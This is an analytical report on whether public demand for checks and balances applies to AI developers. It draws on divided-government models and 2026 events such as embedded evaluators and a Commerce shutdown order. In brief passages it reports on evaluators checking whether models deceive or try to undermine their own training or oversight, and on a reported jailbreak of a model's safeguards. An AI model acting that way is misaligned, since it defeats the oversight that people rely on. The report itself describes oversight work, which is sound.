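# Does public demand for checks and balances extend to governing AI developers?

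## What a demand for checks on AI developers would mean

Checks and balances let separate holders of power block or correct one another. Under the United States Constitution, for example, Congress passes laws, the president can veto them, and the courts can strike them down. Since the 1980s political scientists have argued over whether ordinary voters care about such arrangements, and in particular whether some voters deliberately split control of the government between two parties. A similar question now arises about the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many Americans doubt that these developers do enough about the risks of AI. They may want checks and balances on the developers, or something simpler, such as safer products. Researchers do not appear to have asked them directly, so any link between the research on voters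 and the separate polling on AI is an inference.

### Madison's argument for divided power

James Madison made the classic case for checks in *Federalist 51* (1788), while the states were still deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. He argued that the main protection against one branch of government taking over the others is to give the people who run each branch the legal means to resist and a personal motive for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who defends the Senate's powers out of vanity still provides a check on the other branches. Madison also wanted officials to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature controlled would be independent in name only.

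Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," and since the people who govern are not angels either, somebody has to control them too. He treated the government's dependence on voters as the primary control and mutual restraint among officials as the backup.

A president and a congressional majority from the same party often share donors and voters and tend to win or lose together at the next election, so the majority has less motive to resist the president than Madison hoped. Divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and another controls at least one house of Congress, restores that motive. Voters can create divided government because they elect presidents and members of Congress separately, and according to one account, the balancing model, some do so deliberately.

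### Regulation, outside supervision and divided power

If checks and balances applied to AI developers, a regulator could stop a company from releasing a new model, and a court could overrule the regulator. The company could refuse a government order, such as a demand to remove a safeguard, until a judge settled the matter.

Someone who wants AI regulated wants rules, perhaps a duty to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, but may not mind who applies them. If the company tested its own models honestly and held back the dangerous ones, that person would get what they wanted even if the regulator did very little.

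Someone who wants outside supervision wants a regulator because they do not trust a company to assess its own work. They could do without a court, and might even prefer to, since a regulator that no judge can overrule moves faster. They would probably see the company's power to refuse the regulator as a loophole.

Someone who wants power over AI divided needs the whole arrangement. They want a court that can check the regulator even if they like the regulator, because the next one may be worse. They also have to accept that the company they distrust keeps some power to say no. Wanting only regulation, outside supervision or more competition falls short of a full demand for checks and balances. Competition divides the market, but it doesn't let one company stop another from releasing whatever it likes.

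Polls often don't distinguish between these wishes. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). All the people just described could have given both answers, and so could someone who wanted the president to run the AI companies personally. The figures are good evidence that people are worried, but they don't show who people think should have the power to act.

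### What the developers have agreed to

In December 2026, much of what restrained American AI developers depended on their own consent. Each leading company has a safety policy in which it commits to test its models for severe risks and to add safeguards as the models grow more dangerous. The company writes the policy itself and decides whether a model has reached one of the danger levels in it.

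A disagreement that autumn shows how much discretion this leaves developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's account of the risk that AI might take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

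METR could form an opinion because Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer to the public for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, since some of the material would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders read it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal tools, though the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

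In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to tell readers about the removal and could state its main conclusions freely.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, it announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment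 Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge, but thought it worth welcoming because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

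Nobody was forcing the company to embed evaluators, which is a problem if they are meant to be a check. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke its authority. Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Anthropic does ask that its evaluators hold no equity in the company, which is close to Madison's rule about salaries, but they still depend on it for access. Gyges goes too far, though, in concluding that embedding looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic within weeks of moving in, and regulators, reporters and courts can all use a finding like that, so an embedded evaluator is closest to a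 witness in the example of the regulator, the court and the company.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that he likened to a constitution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The Straits Times reported that he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it. A moral promise among the companies does not give anyone the means to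 stop someone else, as a constitution in Madison's sense would.

### What the government can force

In early summer 2026, the federal government also opted for a voluntary scheme. On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed several agencies to design a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump also wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model.

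Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Rozenshtein, relays the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic refused, and the letter followed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a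 few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The company complied with the directive. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but that the directive had not followed such a process.

Commerce relied on export-control law. The department can privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters mainly to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and it is doubtful that they can use one to switch off an AI model. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, draws on the letter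 and is more skeptical. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, yet Commerce barred all foreign nationals. And a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work), so it is hard to see what Anthropic has exported.

A court might have agreed. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The order lasted eighteen days, very little time for a judge to settle a new question of law. Judges also have little practice at second-guessing this part of the department. Its decisions to place foreign firms on its export blacklist get only limited judicial review, Moloney (2025) notes.

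In June 2026, a regulator could stop a release, but a court could not act quickly enough to affect the outcome. The company could refuse a request but not an order, and its refusal seems to have led to the order.

Other developers could learn from this. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and Altman publicly called this "bad news". The administration cleared a general launch in early July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the framework has been voluntary in name only since the letter to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank critical of this president, and its claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is a guess about motive. Sacks's account makes the guess more credible, because he says that a company that refused a request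 received an order soon afterwards.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's piece, so the two give one person's view. He grants that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action may even have been legitimate. He objects that the executive branch now does this alone, and he wants Congress to add public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power to override the president. As a hypothetical example, he says an administration with secret rules could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

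### Surveys in place of votes

Anthropic, Rozenshtein and Conner all want a legal process that binds the government as well as the companies. It is harder to find out whether the public wants one, because citizens don't vote on who controls AI or runs OpenAI, or on whether a judge should have reviewed the letter of 12 June before it took effect. They elect the president, who appoints the commerce secretary, and the Congress that could rewrite export law, but they base those votes on prices, wars, immigration and many other issues.

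Researchers who study divided government can compare what people tell an interviewer with how the same electorate votes. For AI, they have to rely on surveys, which are a weak substitute for votes. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, and few have probably thought much about export-control letters, so the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. To distinguish people who want checks from people who want a strong regulator, an interviewer would have to ask supporters of a regulator that can stop a release whether a court should be able to overrule the regulator, and whether the company should ever be free to refuse to comply.

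## The view that citizens divide power on purpose

Ronald Reagan won the 1984 presidential election in a landslide, yet Republican candidates for the House of Representatives got only 47% of the national vote, according to a review essay in The American Prospect (1992). Many people must have voted for both Reagan and a Democratic representative. Republican leaders blamed gerrymandered districts and the advantages of incumbency, but some political scientists thought these voters might have wanted divided government. If many citizens do split control of government on purpose, they might also want control of AI divided among actors who restrain one another. The best argument for this balancing view of AI comes from the study of elections.

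### Fiorina's voter in the middle

The political scientist Morris Fiorina proposed the standard version in 1988 and developed it in his book *Divided Government*. Parties and voters all have positions on one line running from left to right. When one party controls everything, policy ends up at that party's position. When the parties share control, policy ends up somewhere between them, so voters who find both parties too extreme can get closer to what they want by giving each party a branch. This motive is policy balancing. Lacy, Niou and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Preferences for Divided Government*, write the model as a weighted average:

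O = wPe + (1 − w)Pl

Here O is the policy that voters expect, Pe is the position of the party that holds the executive, and Pl is the position of the party that holds the legislature. The weight w is the executive's share of influence over policy, from 0 to 1.

Lacy and colleagues put the Democrats at 2 and the Republicans at 6, and consider a voter at 5, who leans Republican but finds the party a little too far to the right. Suppose this voter believes the president has somewhat more influence than Congress, so that w is 0.6. A Republican president with a Democratic Congress produces policy at 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, which is closer to 5 than any alternative.

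| President | Congress | Policy if w = 0.6 | Distance from 5 | Policy if w = 0.4 | Distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Democratic | 4.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Republican | Republican | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Democratic | Republican | 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the voter decides that Congress is the stronger branch, and w falls to 0.4, the two kinds of divided government swap policy outcomes. A Democratic president with a Republican Congress now gives 4.4 and becomes the voter's first choice. The voter still wants the same policy, and in both cases prefers Republicans in the stronger branch and Democrats in the weaker one. If the branches are equally strong, both kinds of divided government give 4, which is as far from the voter's ideal as unified Republican government, so the voter no longer has a reason to split the ticket. This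 voter's preference for divided government therefore depends on a fairly fine judgment about which branch is stronger.

Voters nearer the center have a more robust reason to balance. With w at 0.6, everyone between 2.8 and 5.2 prefers some form of divided government to either party ruling alone. A voter at 5.5 is still to the left of the Republicans but prefers full Republican control, because 6 is closer than 4.4. The range of balancers grows as the parties move apart. If the Democrats moved to 0 and the Republicans to 8, it would run from 1.6 to 6.4, twice as wide. Ticket-splitting should therefore be more common when the parties are polarized than when they are similar, a prediction that *The Jeffords Switch and Public Support for Divided Government* (2005) treats as crucial to the theory.

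This view assumes that divided government produces policies between the two parties' positions, which it sometimes does. Military spending rose from 5.3% of national output in 1981 to 6.5% in 1986, when the Democrats regained control of Congress and ended the increases, as Alesina and Carliner (1991) recount in their introduction to *Politics and Economics in the Eighties*. But in the same volume Mathew McCubbins argues that divided control also raised total spending. Republicans wanted more for defense and Democrats wanted more for domestic programs, so they agreed to fund both. Voters who wanted a budget between the two parties' budgets got one larger than either party would have chosen alone. The averaging formula works for disputes in which each side gives up something the other dislikes, but it works badly when each side can win the other's agreement by giving it what it wants.

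### Separable and nonseparable preferences

Unlike ordinary partisans, balancers have nonseparable preferences, meaning that who they want in control of one branch depends on who controls the other. A separable preference stays the same whoever controls the other branch.

The voter at 5, with w at 0.6, wants a Republican president whichever party runs Congress, but their choice for Congress depends on the president. Under a Republican president they want a Democratic Congress, because 4.4 is closer to 5 than 6 is. Under a Democratic president they want a Republican Congress, because 3.6 is closer to 5 than 2 is. Lacy and colleagues call this ranking partially nonseparable. At w = 0.4, the voter always wants a Republican Congress, and their choice of president depends on which party runs Congress.

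A voter at 4.2 is a purer case. With w at 0.6, they prefer both kinds of divided government to both kinds of unified government, so whichever party holds one branch, they want the opposing party to hold the other. This preference is completely nonseparable. A voter at 6 ranks unified Republican government first and a Republican president with a Democratic Congress second. This voter is not balancing, because they want Republicans to hold both branches and, if that isn't possible, would rather have a Republican president than a Republican Congress.

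*Party balancing and voting for congress in the 1996 national election* (1999) treats nonseparable preferences as a requirement for balancing. This requirement is easy to miss in a survey. A Democrat who expects a Republican president may say that divided government sounds good because they want a Democratic Congress, even though they would also like a Democratic president. Lacy and colleagues found far fewer supporters of divided government when they asked questions that allowed for this.

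The same confusion could arise with AI. Someone might want a strict regulator over OpenAI regardless of how much power the company had, and that preference would be separable, just as a loyal Republican's is.

### A whole electorate of balancers

In Fiorina's model, a voter chooses among four fixed outcomes. In a real election, the outcome depends on how everyone else votes, and a voter who wants a somewhat stronger opposition in Congress doesn't want an overwhelming one. The economist Alberto Alesina and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal built this into the model in a series of papers. *A Theory of Divided Government* (Alesina and Rosenthal 1996) gives the mature version, in which policy depends on who is president and on each party's share of the legislature. Each vote for the opposition moves policy a little further from the president's position.

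Their logic is easiest to follow in an early version, *Partisan Cycles in Congressional Elections and the Macroeconomy* (Alesina and Rosenthal, 1988), which treats the midterm election separately. In an invented example, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, and an unconstrained Democratic president would set policy at 30 and a Republican at 70. Each percentage point of the congressional vote that goes to the opposition moves policy a quarter of a point toward the opposition's side. In this version, Congress doesn't constrain the president for the first two years, so the presidential race is a choice between 30 and 70, and voters to the left of 50 choose the Democrat.

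If the Democrat narrowly wins, voters to the left of 44 vote Democratic at the midterm and those to the right vote Republican. The Republicans get 56% of the vote, which pulls policy 14 points to the right, from 30 to 44. This is an equilibrium as Alesina and Rosenthal define it, because no voter would prefer their own party to have received fewer votes. Everyone who voted Republican wants policy at 44 or further right, and everyone who voted Democratic wants it at 44 or further left.

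If too many voters backed the Republicans, say everyone to the right of 30, the party would get 70% and policy would land at 47.5. A voter at 40 who had backed the Republicans to restrain the president would then find policy too far to the right and wish the party had done worse. Such voters would go back to the Democrats until the dividing line reached 44.

The people between 44 and 50 produce the midterm loss. They voted for the Democrat two years earlier and vote Republican now. They needn't be disappointed in the president, whose preferred policy of 30 was always too far left for them but closer than 70. With a Republican in the White House, the people between 50 and 56 switch to the Democrats at the midterm, so the president's party loses votes in either case.

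In the 1996 version, Congress and the president share power from the start, and voters choose both on the same day. A single vote almost never changes a national result, so many odd voting patterns would count as stable if each voter considered only their own ballot. Alesina and Rosenthal therefore count a pattern as stable only if no group of voters could do better by switching together in a way its members would stick to. The stable patterns include ones in which some voters split their tickets, and under some conditions one party wins the presidency and the other wins Congress.

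Voters can also balance the parties in a presidential year, but they have to guess who will win the presidency. A Republican vote for Congress restrains a Democratic president but strengthens a Republican one. By the midterm, voters know which party holds the presidency. In *The midterm cycle*, a chapter in a 1995 book, Alesina and Rosenthal call this difference the key to the cycle. According to *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking* (Bos and Judd, 2026), the president's party lost House seats in 20 of the previous 22 midterms, which fits this explanation, though other theories also predict losses.

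Many theories of elections hold that voters reward the president's party for good times. The voters in the 1988 model care only about the future, and vote to restrain a Democratic president even in a boom. Alesina and Rosenthal thought the American economy gave them an unusual chance to test the two views against each other, because growth since the Second World War had tended to be above average in the first half of Democratic presidencies. Their model predicts that Democrats will lose votes in those midterms, while the other theories predict that voters will reward them for the growth.

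One can reasonably doubt that voters do anything like this arithmetic. The 1988 model assumes that they know exactly what each party wants. And Lacy and colleagues point out that a voter can affect only one state's electoral votes, one House seat and at most two Senate seats, which gives the voter little power to divide a national government. Fiorina replies that voters behave as if they were balancing, without necessarily intending to. For example, a moderate who feels uneasy about a president and votes for the other party at the midterm behaves as the model requires.

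Weber (2021), in *Voice and Balancing in US Congressional Elections*, suggests another reason to cast a balancing vote. A supporter of the president's party can use a midterm vote to complain, with an implied threat to defect at the next presidential election. The complaint may be worth making even where the result of the local House race is not in doubt. Mebane (2000), in *Coordination, Moderation, and Institutional Balancing in American Presidential and House Elections*, argued that voters coordinate. His models in which each voter considered what others were likely to do fit survey data from 1976 to 1996 better than models in which voters tried to moderate policy without considering this.

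### Different parties for different jobs

Gary Jacobson's 1990 explanation involves much less calculation by voters. He argued that many voters trusted the Republicans to manage the economy, keep taxes low and defend American interests abroad, and trusted the Democrats to run domestic programs and distribute government money. Presidents do more of the first kind of work, such as negotiating with a hostile dictator, while members of Congress do more of the second, such as sorting out a constituent's Social Security check. So these voters chose a Republican president and a Democratic Congress for the jobs they trusted each party to do.

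A preference like this is separable, meaning that the voter wants a Republican president whichever party controls Congress, and a Democratic Congress whichever party holds the presidency. They have no particular wish for the two to restrain each other. Jacobson's voter and Fiorina's may cast identical ballots, but only Fiorina's might also be content with a Democratic president and a Republican Congress.

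The parties did swap places in 1994, when Republicans won both houses under a Democratic president, Bill Clinton. Dean Lacy's *Back from Intermission* (1998) notes that this undermined Jacobson's theory, which had become the conventional wisdom because it explained the only kind of divided government Americans had seen since 1948. Before that election, Alvarez and Schousen's *Policy Moderation or Conflicting Expectations?* (1993) had tested both accounts on survey data and found strong support for Jacobson's and little for Fiorina's policy moderation model. The 1994 election doesn't overturn that result, but it does suggest that trust in particular parties for particular jobs can't be the whole explanation.

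A pattern like Jacobson's could appear in opinion about AI. A person might trust companies to find flaws in their own models and trust the government to decide which foreign buyers may use them. They would favor a role for both and sound like a supporter of checks and balances, but they might be annoyed if the government second-guessed the engineers or the company challenged an export decision in court.

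### Fear of concentrated power

Lewis-Beck and Nadeau (2004), in *Split-Ticket Voting*, tested cognitive Madisonianism, the idea that voters choose different parties for president and Congress so that each can check the other. They described voters who "seek to divide power and balance policy," which combines two motives. Other researchers often combine them too. For example, the article on the Jeffords switch treats cognitive Madisonianism and policy balancing as a single explanation.

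Someone might want control divided because a compromise between the parties would suit them, or because they think anyone with unchecked power will eventually abuse it, including people they agree with. The second motive is power dispersion. The term "cognitive Madisonianism" fits this motive best, since Madison's argument was about ambition and abuse rather than compromise.

Among centrists the two motives are hard to distinguish, because both lead to a completely nonseparable preference for divided government. Among people with strong views, they can lead to different preferences. A voter at 6, who agrees with the Republicans about everything, has no policy-balancing reason to want a Democratic Congress, since it would move policy from 6 to 4.4. A voter at the same position who feared concentrated power might still want one, accepting worse policy so that somebody could investigate the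 president.

Power dispersion is the idea closest to the question of who controls AI. Most people have no settled position on how many tests a company should run before it releases a model, so they have nothing to balance. But they can still have a view about whether one company, or one president, should have sole control of a very powerful technology. Conner's worry about a secretive licensing system that favors one party's committee before an election concerns this kind of control, and it would apply even if every decision about model safety were correct.

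### The model applied to AI

None of these political scientists applied their models to AI companies. The extension below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. It is useful mainly because the two motives lead to different predictions in it.

In a hypothetical example, strictness runs from 0, where a company may release any model it likes, to 10, where nobody may release a new model. Strictness is 2 if companies decide alone and 8 if the government does. If they share control equally and compromise, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

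Sharing gives a citizen at 5 exactly the strictness they want. A citizen at 7 prefers government control, which is 1 point from their preferred strictness, while sharing is 2 points away. A citizen at 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8, is indifferent between the two, and anyone above that wants the government to decide alone. Likewise, anyone below 3.5 wants to leave the decision to the companies.

If people who worry more about AI want it handled more strictly, policy balancing predicts that the most worried citizens will reject shared control, because giving the companies a say would only weaken the rules. Support for sharing should peak among moderately worried people and be lower among those who worry less or more.

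Power dispersion doesn't predict that decline. People motivated only by fear of concentrated power want sharing whether they stand at 3, 5 or 10. Most people presumably care about both strictness and power, so the model can include how many points of strictness a citizen would give up to avoid a single controller. A citizen at 9 is 1 point from their ideal under government control and 4 points from it under sharing, so they give up 3 points by choosing sharing. The same is true for everyone from 8 upward. If they would give up more than 3 points to avoid a single controller, even the most worried citizens will choose sharing.

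Finding very worried people who wanted companies and courts to keep the power to resist a government regulator would therefore be informative, because policy balancing can't easily explain them. Finding worried people who wanted the government to decide alone would be less informative. They might be policy balancers who thought sharing power was too lax, but they might equally have never wanted any balance and just liked the idea of a strong regulator.

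The result also depends on w, the weight citizens think the government would have in a partnership, which matters as much here as it does for presidents and Congress. Suppose people believe the companies would be in charge of any partnership, with the government's weight only 0.3. Shared control then gives 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, and the point above which citizens prefer government control drops from 6.5 to 5.9. A citizen at 6 would prefer an equal partnership to government control, but would prefer government control to this partnership. If the government's weight is 0.7, shared control gives 6.2 and the threshold rises to 7.1.

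Under voluntary arrangements like those of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decide how much outside evaluators may see. Many people probably see these arrangements as partnerships in which the government has little power. Someone who dismisses such an arrangement as a sham might still support one that gave a public body real power. Survey questions about "shared control" that don't specify who wins a disagreement will mix up opinions about the two kinds of arrangement.

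### Where the comparison with elections fails

Voters choose both parties in a divided government and can vote either of them out, but nobody elected the management of an AI company. Splitting a ticket gives each party a share of power through a process most people accept, while sharing control with a company lets a private business keep power it already has. A citizen who favors divided government in Washington might therefore see no reason to give Google DeepMind a veto.

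This also weakens the case for sharing control in the numerical example, where the citizen at 5 wants to share it only because the government's position is fixed at 8. Parties stay apart in the election models because, as Alesina and Rosenthal assumed in 1988, a candidate cannot make a binding promise to govern from the center. A voter in the middle therefore has no centrist to vote for. But with AI, a citizen who finds the government too strict could look for a party with a milder AI policy and get to 5 without leaving any power with the companies.

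There are also more than two holders of power. Lacy and colleagues mention a variant of the balancing model in which the president bargains with a House and a Senate controlled by different parties, so the model can include three or more. But several AI developers release models separately, without first averaging their positions. If four companies are careful and the fifth isn't, the public still has to live with whatever the fifth releases. The industry's overall strictness may therefore be closer to that of its least strict company than to any weighted average.

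Parties might change their positions once they expect to share power. Alesina and Rosenthal (2000), in *Polarized platforms and moderate policies with checks and balances*, found that parties which expect a compromise have an added reason to start far apart, and may even adopt platforms more extreme than what they really want. Similarly, a company that expected a regulator to push for stricter rules could ask for looser rules than it needed. The compromise might still end up near the middle, but citizens would find it harder to work out what either side would do if left alone, which they need to know to balance the two.

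Checks can also make policy less moderate. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, points out that when many bodies must agree to pass a law, many must also agree to repeal it. A faction that briefly has enough power to pass an extreme law then has more reason to do so, because its opponents will struggle to undo it. For AI, that law could be a near-total ban or a permanent promise to leave the companies alone. This should trouble people who want checks in order to get moderate rules. It matters less to people who want checks to stop one group from controlling everything, although they would also have to worry about the moment when the checks failed.

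The averaging formula fits worst for the decisions with the highest stakes. A tax rate can be set halfway between two proposals, but a company either releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or it doesn't, and running half of the safety tests as a compromise may not remove half of the danger. The outcome then depends on who can block the release. If a release needs the consent of both the company and the government, the stricter of the two decides, and shared control gives a strictness of 8 instead of 5. The citizen at 9 then loses nothing by sharing control, so the prediction that worried people will reject it no longer follows. If either can go ahead without the other, the laxer one decides, and shared control gives a strictness of 2.

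Some theorists treat divided government as a set of vetoes. *Legislative Priorities and the Structure of Government*, a preliminary paper by Loeper and Dziuda (2021), models a government in which one party proposes reforms and the other can block them. Each policy has only two possible settings, with no midpoint, and the government can change only one policy at a time. Voters in the model still elect a divided government, because the veto stops the party in power from spending its limited time on divisive reforms and leaves room for ones that everyone wants.

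Applied to AI, this gives citizens a reason to want control over a model's release divided between two parties, even though a model can't be partly released. But they would have to care about what happens when the two parties disagree. A deadlock keeps the model off the market if the rule requires approval in advance, but lets it into public use if the company can go ahead unless the government stops it. A respondent who says that companies and government should "share" control could have either rule in mind.

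## Three rival explanations of public demand for checks

People may say that companies and the government should share control of AI for reasons other than wanting balance. The partisan explanation is that they want checks only on those they oppose. They may support shared control to constrain a president they dislike, then drop the idea once their own party wins. The strong-authority explanation is that they want one public authority strong enough to overrule the companies. The risk-control explanation is that they want AI made safe and care little how control is divided.

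### Checks for the other side

Nearly all Americans say they support democracy, yet politicians who attack democratic rules still win elections. The partisan explanation is that voters support the rules in general but make exceptions for their own party. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested this by having people choose between candidates instead of asking what they believed. In August and September 2018, 1,691 American voters each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. This was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the candidates' features varied at random, including their party, age, gender, race, profession, experience, and policies on one economic and one social issue. In seven of the choices, only one candidate had taken an undemocratic position. In four, neither had, which gave the researchers a baseline.

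Two of the undemocratic positions attacked checks and balances. In one, a candidate said that a governor from their own party should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators didn't cooperate. In the other, the candidate said that such a governor should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The researchers worded these positions neutrally and gave the opposing candidate an equally bland one, such as having served on a committee that set the legislature's schedule.

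In their *Appendix* (2019), Graham and Svolik list real politicians who did similar things. Terry McAuliffe, a Democratic governor of Virginia, bypassed a Republican legislature in 2016 with executive orders that restored voting rights to more than 200,000 people with felony convictions. The state's supreme court ruled the orders unconstitutional. Paul LePage, a Republican governor of Maine, refused to carry out a Medicaid expansion that voters had approved.

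Respondents punished candidates for undemocratic positions, which cut their average vote share from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. Promising to ignore the courts reduced vote share by 14.1 points, and backing rule by executive order reduced it by 10.5. Losses that large would defeat most candidates in a close race. But random assignment produced many unusual candidates, and when Graham and Svolik looked only at the combinations of party and policy that voters typically see in real elections, the average loss fell to 3.5 points. Respondents also punished candidates more for underpaying their taxes or having affairs than for attacking democratic rules.

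Party loyalty explains much of this leniency. When a Democrat faced a Republican and both had neutral records, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8% still did, so only about 13% of the party's supporters abandoned the candidate over the violation. Among respondents who had been willing to vote for the other party's candidate, about a third abandoned that candidate for taking an undemocratic position. Graham and Svolik estimated partisan bias at 0.48, on a scale where 0 means punishing both parties equally and 1 means punishing only the other party.

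They explain the leniency with a model in which each voter weighs policy against democracy. With a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

u = −a(x − p)² − dM

Here x is the policy the voter wants, p is the candidate's policy and a is how much the issue matters to the voter. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and d is how much the voter cares about that. In one illustration, the candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2, a is 8 and d is 2. Voters between −0.31 and 0.31 then choose the more democratic candidate, whichever of the two that is, and everyone further out chooses the candidate whose policy they prefer. If the candidates moved out to −0.4 and 0.4, the range of voters who put democracy first would halve. Voters would care about democracy as much as before, but they would have to give up more on policy to defend it.

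Polarization therefore has opposite effects in the two theories. As the parties move apart, more voters want divided government in the balancing model, but fewer will defend checks and balances in Graham and Svolik's model when doing so helps the other party. Both can be true, since wanting an opposition Congress is different from voting against your own candidate, but the second effect would make the public less likely to protect checks on a government it likes. The experiment supports this second effect. Undemocratic candidates lost 12.9 points among respondents who saw little policy difference between the two candidates, but only 3 points among those who strongly preferred one of them.

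A real election provides similar evidence. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, assaulted a reporter the night before the election. Many Montanans had already voted by absentee ballot, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted after hearing the news. Voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by six points.

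On the partisan view, complaints about the letter that forced Anthropic to shut down its two newest models in June 2026 may not reflect demand for checks. A Democrat who objected that no judge had reviewed the letter may mostly have objected to President Trump, and might have accepted the same letter from a Democratic president. A Republican who wanted the president free to act might want judges to review such letters once a Democrat held the office. Someone who really wanted checks would want a judge to review the letter whichever party held the presidency.

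The experiment doesn't support the most cynical version of this view. A bias of 0.48 is about halfway between principle and pure partisanship, and undemocratic candidates lost votes even among their own supporters. AI also doesn't yet divide Americans the way a governor's party does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the letter went out. In that survey, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. If people simply wanted power for their own side, Republicans should have favored government-led standards more than Democrats did, because the Republican Party ran the government.

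Republicans were more supportive of national-security testing of advanced models, by 65% to 56%, and Trump had just ordered agencies to design this kind of oversight. But Republicans also favored security measures in general, so the gap may have had little to do with him. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a clearer party gap in an April 2026 poll, with Republicans more opposed to AI regulation. That looks more like a long-standing dislike of regulation than a response to who was in power.

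### Why voters might remove checks on a president

People who hold the strong-authority view worry that AI companies will exploit every check on the government. The best reason to take this worry seriously comes from Latin America. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) asked in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* why voters in several countries had chosen to give their presidents more power. If checks stop presidents from enriching themselves, most voters should want as many as possible.

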